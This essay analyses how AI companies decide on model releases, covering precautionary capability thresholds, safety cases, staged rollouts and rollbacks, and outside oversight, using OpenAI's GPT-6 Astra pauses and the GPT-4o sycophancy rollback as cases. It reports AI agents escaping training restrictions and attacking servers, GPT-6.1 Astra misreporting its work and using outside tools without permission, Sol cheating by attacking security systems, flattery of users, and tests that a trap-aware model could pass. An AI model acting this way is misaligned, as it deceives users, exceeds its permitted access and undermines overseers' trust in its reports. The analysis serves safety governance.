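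OpenAI is vaguer about who decides. It says the SAG may review its determinations and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them, but it doesn't say who makes them. An evaluator with doubts about an alignment test might not know whom to convince. The description also leaves open whether those doubts would keep the model at its current stage, as they would if the burden of proof were on whoever wanted to advance it.

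### Treating a model as dangerous when danger cannot be ruled out

AI companies more often apply a milder form of the rule. If they cannot show that a model is below a capability threshold, they treat it as having crossed the threshold and add the corresponding safeguards. They can then release the model without settling how dangerous it is.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could give people significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence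 that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By December, the company was planning as though its new models could also pose a "High" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*).

Under these decisions, companies had to show that a model's safeguards worked, rather than that the model was safe without them. This can be easier to show, because a company can measure how often its filters block questions about building a biological weapon, but it cannot ethically test whether a novice could build one with the model's help.

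The same approach had larger consequences for GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ones, and needs safeguards during development as well. When the company announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattacks, it therefore had to restrict its own researchers.

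A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained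 full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The evidence was much stronger than a benchmark score, because the model had done the dangerous thing itself. Someone still had to judge whether the examples OpenAI described (a browser, its JavaScript software and an operating system) satisfied either condition.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and it released the model that month. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to talk it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a clear improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI therefore also relied on filters outside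 the model, closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, and limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack without being asked. It gave the model extremely difficult or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap would also have held back.

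Precautionary classification has drawbacks even when a model stays on schedule. OpenAI expected its safeguards for Astra to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Nick Mo, head of the security company Ridge Security, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that restricting legitimate customers only makes defence harder. Attackers, he says, already use freely available models with similar abilities, which others have modified so that they don't refuse requests. His argument is strongest where free models are as capable as Astra, and weaker for abilities that only Astra has, which OpenAI's tests were trying to identify.

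### The pauses in training

OpenAI also halted training twice in the summer of 2026, after its models got past restrictions on what they could reach during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the Astra slowdown may be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

The first pause was a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI announced on 18 August. The largest planned run did not restart until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. OpenAI had also stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not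 proceed until their work met the new requirements, and that this would take "as long as it takes to get there", according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

The second pause began after an incident on 20 September and lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. It covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models.

OpenAI had seen models break through its restrictions, which is stronger evidence than an inconclusive test, so people with any of the five views might have decided to stop. The burden of proof mattered more in deciding when to start again. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment, and did not treat the absence of a new incident as enough.

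The halts also delayed safety research, which needs the same models and computers. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first, but some of the work that could have supplied the missing evidence still had to wait. Any organisation that holds a model until it knows more needs a way to keep studying it safely during the hold.

Some burdens continued after training resumed. OpenAI has built a large collection of stored web pages to replace live internet access in training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) recalls that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He had also questioned whether the safety benefit justified the burden for a company acting alone. The stored pages avoid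 part of that burden, but not the competitive disadvantage, which PYMNTS highlighted in its headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had planned for October. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it had also become more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said that this was not one of the models affected by the September pause.

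This decision was easier than it may appear, because the tests showed that the new model did worse than the old one on qualities OpenAI considered important. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned release, but not what it would have done if the tests had been ambiguous and the safety staff divided.

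OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 18 November still described it as a model it had held back. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and to developers, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. OpenAI had hoped to train the same base model further for later versions of GPT-6, so the new model may have come partly from that work. If so, OpenAI lost some time and some training by holding the update, but not the whole model.

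### Can anyone show that a model is safe?

Critics object that nobody can prove the absence of danger, because a model that has passed every test might still fail the next one. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If companies had to prove safety with certainty, they could never release an update.

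Supporters reply that they ask for less than that. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. The claim in the coding example was limited to 10,000 tasks, one kind of harm and a 5% chance, and evidence could support or refute it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* notes that Anthropic's 2025 safety policy similarly required an argument that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels".

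This reply works well for harms that are fairly common or limited in scale. It is less convincing for a catastrophe that must not happen even once in ten million uses, because nobody can run enough tests to show that directly. The developer then has to argue that the model lacks a necessary ability or has no way to cause the harm. Both arguments may fail for a highly capable model with wide access. The rule would then in effect ban such a model until researchers found better methods, and people who think the danger is great enough will regard that as the right result.

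### Who pays for the delay

Delaying an update can also harm people, and a reviewer who asks only whether the update is safe will miss that harm. Suppose an update closes a security hole that attackers use to break into four customers' systems a week. If its developers need ten weeks to complete the safety case, attackers will break into another 40 customers' systems in that time.

Supporters can meet much of this objection by requiring the same kind of evidence for the version already in use. The top claim could be that customers will be safer with the update than without it, and the 40 break-ins would then count in the update's favour. The comparison is harder for an update that adds a new ability, since the people who would benefit are difficult to identify in advance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described a limited "defenders window" in which AI could help people strengthen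 important systems before powerful means of attack become widespread. If he is right, a month's delay to a model like Astra could leave some of those systems open to attack.

In an OpenAI policy essay, Lehane writes that the company should put its safety standards first if it can meet them only by slowing the growth of AI capabilities. But a decision-maker can't work out from this commitment how many weeks of delay a particular doubt justifies.

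### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also fail because the people writing it want to conclude that the system is safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of the UK's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the fleet with the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and that the accident was avoidable.

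Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to support that belief. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to the ministry, which accepted the work.

An open hazard is much like an inconclusive test, because nobody has established whether the danger is acceptable. A safety case is meant to come with a requirement to prove safety, but the ministry did not insist on that proof for the Nimrod. If it had, so many open hazards would have been a reason to reject the safety case.

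People who write an AI safety case may have similar reasons to favour a particular answer, since they may have spent months on the model and their colleagues may be waiting to release it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, argued in October 2026 that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he considers this a cultural problem that new rules alone will not solve. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

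One remedy is to appoint an independent challenger to find the gaps. The challenger should be able to read the raw transcripts as well as the authors' summary, and should have no stake in the release date. OpenAI's outside evaluators could do some of this work, since the company says their assessments complement its safety cases. But the Ministry of Defence used the defence technology company QinetiQ as an independent adviser on the Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do the job properly.

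Even a good challenger can only point out gaps in the safety case. If the decision-maker is allowed to accept the case with those gaps open, objectors once again have to prove that the update is dangerous. To prevent this, an organisation could require the safety case's authors to close each gap or narrow the top claim until it no longer depends on the missing evidence.

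## The case for small steps that can be undone

If an organisation holds an update until someone has shown it to be safe, it may be waiting for evidence that only real use can provide. People who favour small steps would instead release the disputed update to a limited number of users and watch what happens. They would do this only if someone would notice harm early and the organisation could restore the old version.

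A limited release reduces the loss from a flaw, though not the chance that there is one. In the two reviewers' dispute, a sound update gained 1 and a flawed one lost 50. If the company starts with 1% of users, a flaw found at that stage loses only about 0.5. If this trial reveals 90% of flaws, a flawed update loses 5.45 on average (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 50), and the break-even probability of a flaw rises from about 2% to 15.5%. The cautious reviewer, who puts the risk at 4.5%, can then recommend going ahead without changing her estimate.

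If the trial revealed only half of the flaws, the break-even point would be 3.8% and she would still hold the update. The trial would have to reveal at least 58% of the flaws to change her recommendation. These figures leave out false alarms. They also assume that the harm grows with the number of users and ends when the company withdraws the update.

### Staged rollout and stopping rules

Software companies often begin a staged rollout with a "canary test". *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix runs one. The company randomly assigns a small share of users to the new version and a comparison group to a copy of the old one. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups must come from the software, and not from a holiday weekend or a change in the audience. If the new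 version does no worse, the company gives it to everyone, or to a larger group first.

A canary test is meant to block a bad release. It has the same design as an A/B test, which companies mostly use to learn which of two versions people prefer. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) explains that developers should end a canary test as soon as they detect harm, to protect the users in it.

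This creates a statistical problem, because developers want to check the results again and again. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if they run it once. If they run it ten times as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Lindon and colleagues, who found that Netflix developers did "peek" in this way, recommend sequential tests, which keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often anyone checks. They add a rule for ending the test when any remaining difference is too small to matter, since a test of a harmless update might otherwise run forever.

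Stopping rules like these are useful when experts disagree about an update. If both sides accept the rules beforehand, neither can end or extend the trial to get the result it wants. The two sides still have to choose what to measure. At Netflix, the average wait for a film to start can stay the same while a few viewers wait much longer, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole range of waiting times.

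### Ways to withdraw an update

Rollback is one of several ways to limit the damage after a release. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models, lists milder measures, such as blocking certain users, capping requests, removing tools and forbidding high-stakes uses. A developer can also withdraw the model completely, along with earlier versions if they may have the same fault. Some of these measures can start automatically when harm might spread faster than people could react, but staff also need to be able to start them by hand in case the monitoring misses something.

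A model becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to build products on it. A hospital or energy company that relied on a model would need a substitute before the developer could safely remove it. This is another reason to keep the first stage small and to finish examining the results before widening access.

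### What OpenAI reviewed before the GPT-4o update

The best-documented test of this approach is an update to GPT-4o, which was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed such updates at the time:

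- Automated tests on fixed questions measured ability in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation, as well as personality.
- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked with the model and judged whether it behaved as the company wanted.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and for hallucination (made-up facts), but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.
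- Potentially frontier models also went through tests for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and through red-teaming, which OpenAI also used for risky new products.
- In a small A/B test, OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Yet its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and employees had discussed the risk for some time. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

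The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Developing the update in small steps therefore did not reveal how the changes would work together.

### The objection and the decision to launch

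OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and chose a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The return rate had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

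The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought something was wrong with HH. One member said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the objectors identified the fault. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, whoever made the decision may have received a vaguer warning than the team could have given.

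OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it based only on testers' subjective impressions. It launched because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' impressions.

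OpenAI also had a third option, and it is the one that small steps would suggest. It could have kept HH in the small trial for another week while the Model Behavior team read conversations and worked out what was bothering them. The release itself was hardly staged at all:

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began the rollout. |
| Friday 25 | The rollout was complete. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. |
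| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | OpenAI monitored early use as users complained about flattery. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the problem. |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday 29 | Free users had the earlier version back, and paying users were to follow that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). |

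ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Everyone already had the update when the company started its two days of monitoring.

### How well the rollback worked

OpenAI removed the update within five days of starting to release it, far sooner than it could have trained a replacement. It could also reduce the harm within hours by changing the system prompt. A new prompt is easy to write, but it has less effect on a model's behaviour than further training, so OpenAI still needed the rollback.

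However, the fault was unusually easy to notice. Users posted absurd examples, such as ChatGPT's opinion that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had also supported delusions and destructive ideas. A model that flattered people more subtly might have stayed in use for months.

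The version that OpenAI restored, the March update known as GG, had part of the same problem. Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August, it switched the default to GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. A rollback can restore the same fault, so people planning one need to check the earlier version for it too.

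### Why users preferred the worse version

The A/B test correctly showed that users liked HH, but HH's fault was one that people like. A larger trial would therefore only have made OpenAI more confident in the misleading result.

Later research has found the same pattern in other models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An organisation choosing between the two models with an A/B test of ratings and return visits would have picked the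 sycophantic one, despite its worse effect on people's judgement.

Evidence from ordinary use supports this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers could seldom see what users did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for harm.

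A more sycophantic model does not always get higher ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared four versions of a model that differed only in their system prompts. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions, and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. In two studies of about 200 people each, participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. An organisation relying on these ratings would therefore have marked down the most accurate version and seen no clear difference between the ordinary version and one that nearly always gave in.

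OpenAI could have settled its dispute over HH with modest extra work by measuring what the objectors were worried about. Suppose the old version flattered users in 10% of its answers and HH did so in 15%. If graders had checked 1,000 answers from each, chance alone would have produced a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Before a trial starts, the objectors should therefore say what they expect to see if they are right, and the organisation should measure that as well as approval.

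### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its first statement, OpenAI said it would change its training and system prompts to reduce sycophancy, strengthen safeguards for honesty, expand its tests and let more users try models before release. It would also give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let them choose between several personalities, and explore ways for the wider public to influence ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI followed this on 2 May with six changes to its review process:

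- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block it. This would apply even if the evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase and give feedback before launch.
- Spot checks and interactive testing would carry more weight in the final decision.
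- It would improve its automated tests and A/B tests.
- It would better test whether models followed the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The company also said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, and there is good evidence that it did. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In early live A/B tests, OpenAI was now measuring how often the models were sycophantic as well as whether users approved, and it found that the rate of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only flattery that the scoring could detect. The live results would have the same weakness if OpenAI scored them the same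 way.

OpenAI took longer to add tests for related faults to its standard review. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it announced that it would test all future models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. On new automated tests, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 50% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance and 27% of those about mental health. An updated version scored 97% and 92%. OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard cases, so the scores do not measure how often the August version failed in ordinary use. But it had released that version to everyone before these tests became part of its standard review.

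OpenAI has kept its promise to let customers choose between personalities. It is less clear whether an expert's unease alone could stop a launch today. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which fits its promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a release, but test results supported that decision.

The incentive to please users also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. HH had also done well on that measure, though it is a reasonable one for many products.

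### Rare and slow harms

A small trial may include too few of the people an update would hurt to reveal the harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, though ChatGPT did not necessarily cause them. Suppose an update raised that share by half. In a trial with 10,000 people on each version, the company would expect about 7 cases on the old version and 10 or 11 on the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need about 112,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% false-alarm rate. On a service with 500 million weekly users, the same increase would affect another 175,000 people a week.

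Finding the cases is also difficult. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones, and these false alarms make a real increase harder to see.

For even rarer dangerous requests, the rule of three shows that a trial with no failures rules out little. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures before they occur. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if that request has not produced it yet. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so the researchers can extrapolate from a small test to as many as 1,000 times more requests.

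Some harms also take time to develop. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and found that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since people who are already struggling may use ChatGPT more. Even so, an A/B test that treats more frequent use as a success could reward a change that leaves users worse off. OpenAI says that recognising risks that become clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

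OpenAI has since developed a way to test a new model before any user sees it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the model misbehaves. The researchers tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

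When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the types of misbehaviour for which both methods gave a prediction. The simulation's estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking", when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it.

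This method would suit a dispute like the one over HH, because it measures what a model does rather than whether people like it. Since the model writes only one reply, the simulation cannot fully show how a model and a user influence each other over weeks. It could replace some of the first stage of a rollout, but not the monitoring that follows.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Restoring an old model does not reverse what people did on the new one's advice. The Times investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases were not confined to the few days when HH was in use, so they are not evidence of what that update did, but they do show that a company can withdraw a model quickly and still be too late for some users.

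A developer also can no longer roll back a model once it publishes the weights, because anyone can keep a copy and the developer cannot limit how they use it. The measures in *Deployment Corrections* are for models that customers use through the developer's own servers, where the developer can refuse a request or switch everyone to another version.

A model can also cause damage before a rollout begins. Starting with a small group of customers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a model still in testing. Developers can also give a model tools and network connections one at a time. But if a single break-in could be disastrous, each step needs safeguards that work the first time.

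### Which updates suit small steps

Supporters can accept these limits and reserve small steps for updates whose likely faults would show up quickly, do limited damage and disappear after a rollback. A few examples show where that leaves them:

| Update | Suitable for small steps? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A faster version of the same model | Yes | Errors and delays show up within hours, and the old version still works. |
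| A friendlier tone | Yes, if graders look for flattery and the trial is long enough | Approval alone can hide the fault, and emotional reliance develops slowly. |
| A repair for a security hole that attackers are using | Yes, with short stages | Most users remain exposed until the rollout is complete. |
| A coding model trained to be more persistent | Only with strong isolation | One break-in could do serious damage, however few people use the model. |
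| Much greater ability to carry out cyberattacks | Only among vetted users | A random sample of the public could include an attacker. |
| Publication of a model's weights | No | The developer cannot recall the copies. |

The row on cyberattacks involves a compromise, because selecting users at random allows a fair comparison of two versions, but a company that fears misuse has to choose its first users carefully. Vetted users are likely to behave better than the public, so a trouble-free trial among them is weak evidence of what would happen after a wider release.

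Before trialling an update that does suit small steps, the experts should agree on how many people will take part, how long each stage will last and which results will end the trial. They also need to name someone who can stop the rollout without first persuading the people who wanted the launch. At OpenAI in April 2025, the Model Behavior team could raise its concerns but not keep the HH version in the small trial.

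## The case for giving someone outside the power to stop

The Model Behavior team worked for the company that wanted to launch HH, and most people who object to an update also work for the company that wants to release it. Their managers decide their pay and whether they keep their jobs. People who want an outside check doubt that even honest advisers in this position can reliably refuse. They would give a veto to someone whose job does not depend on the decision-maker, or at least let that person publish their findings.

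A veto holder can stop a release without persuading anyone. The leader who felt only a tenth of the loss from a flawed update would release it at any risk below about 17%. An outsider who counted all the harm would refuse at any risk above 2%, so a veto would block every update between those two levels. The right to warn publicly leaves the decision with the leader, but gives the leader more to lose from a bad one, because customers, regulators and courts will know about the warning.

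### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board. The original members included Altman, the chief scientist and the head of security, so the committee included some of the people it was reviewing. In September, Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and Altman was no longer a member, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. OpenAI said at the time that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

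The committee's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have complicated or halted this plan. They had already warned OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety after users died (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025).

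In return for letting the plan go ahead, the two officials obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners critical of the restructuring, sets them out. Several affect release decisions:

- The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release.
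- Its chair may sit only on the Foundation's board, but can observe the company's board meetings.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- Within a year, at least one other Foundation director had to be someone who did not sit on the company's board.

The committee can stop a release that the chief executive wants, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do. But OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. In a dispute like the one over HH, the company could argue that flattery was a product quality issue outside the committee's remit.

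The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that a body outside management can delay a release at an AI company. It would be stronger if the public knew which models the committee delayed, for how long and why, since a company may not resist a delay that does it little harm.

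The committee is also less independent than its place in the nonprofit suggests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the company's board. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second such director. Two directors who joined both boards in July run businesses that are OpenAI customers.

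The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own oversight staff. They may depend on the company to tell them when something is wrong. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed that month. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents, though it said the committee would oversee the investigation.

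### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has more influence over who runs the company than over individual releases. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it had five members with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, rising in stages to a majority of the board. Members serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so the chief executive does not appoint them.

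Apart from its say over Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk, the Trust has no direct power to hold back an update. If it thought any other release was dangerous, it would have to work through the directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive. It could do that in response to a pattern of bad decisions, but would struggle to in the last days before a launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic included this as a safeguard in case the arrangement failed, but investors could also use it to weaken the Trust.

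Few people are candidates for such posts. Christiano was one of the Trust's first five members, then worked for the US government, and later joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation.

### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

A business partner can also act as a check. Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI and builds products on its models, says the two companies set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product, and the board reviewed GPT-4 among other models. Neither company worked for the other, so each could in principle refuse a release without the risk of dismissal that an employee faces.

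However, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's clearance, after OpenAI had advised against the test. This account comes from Madhyamam Online's summary of an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft had denied to The New York Times that the tests used GPT-4, but confirmed it after the investigation appeared. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations in an earlier press account, according to Windows Central.

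In a related dispute, OpenAI urged Microsoft to take its time before adding GPT-4 to Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Techyes. OpenAI could not make Microsoft wait, and Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023. OpenAI's warning proved sound within days, when users found that the chatbot could insult them and lie to them. Microsoft quickly restricted its answers.

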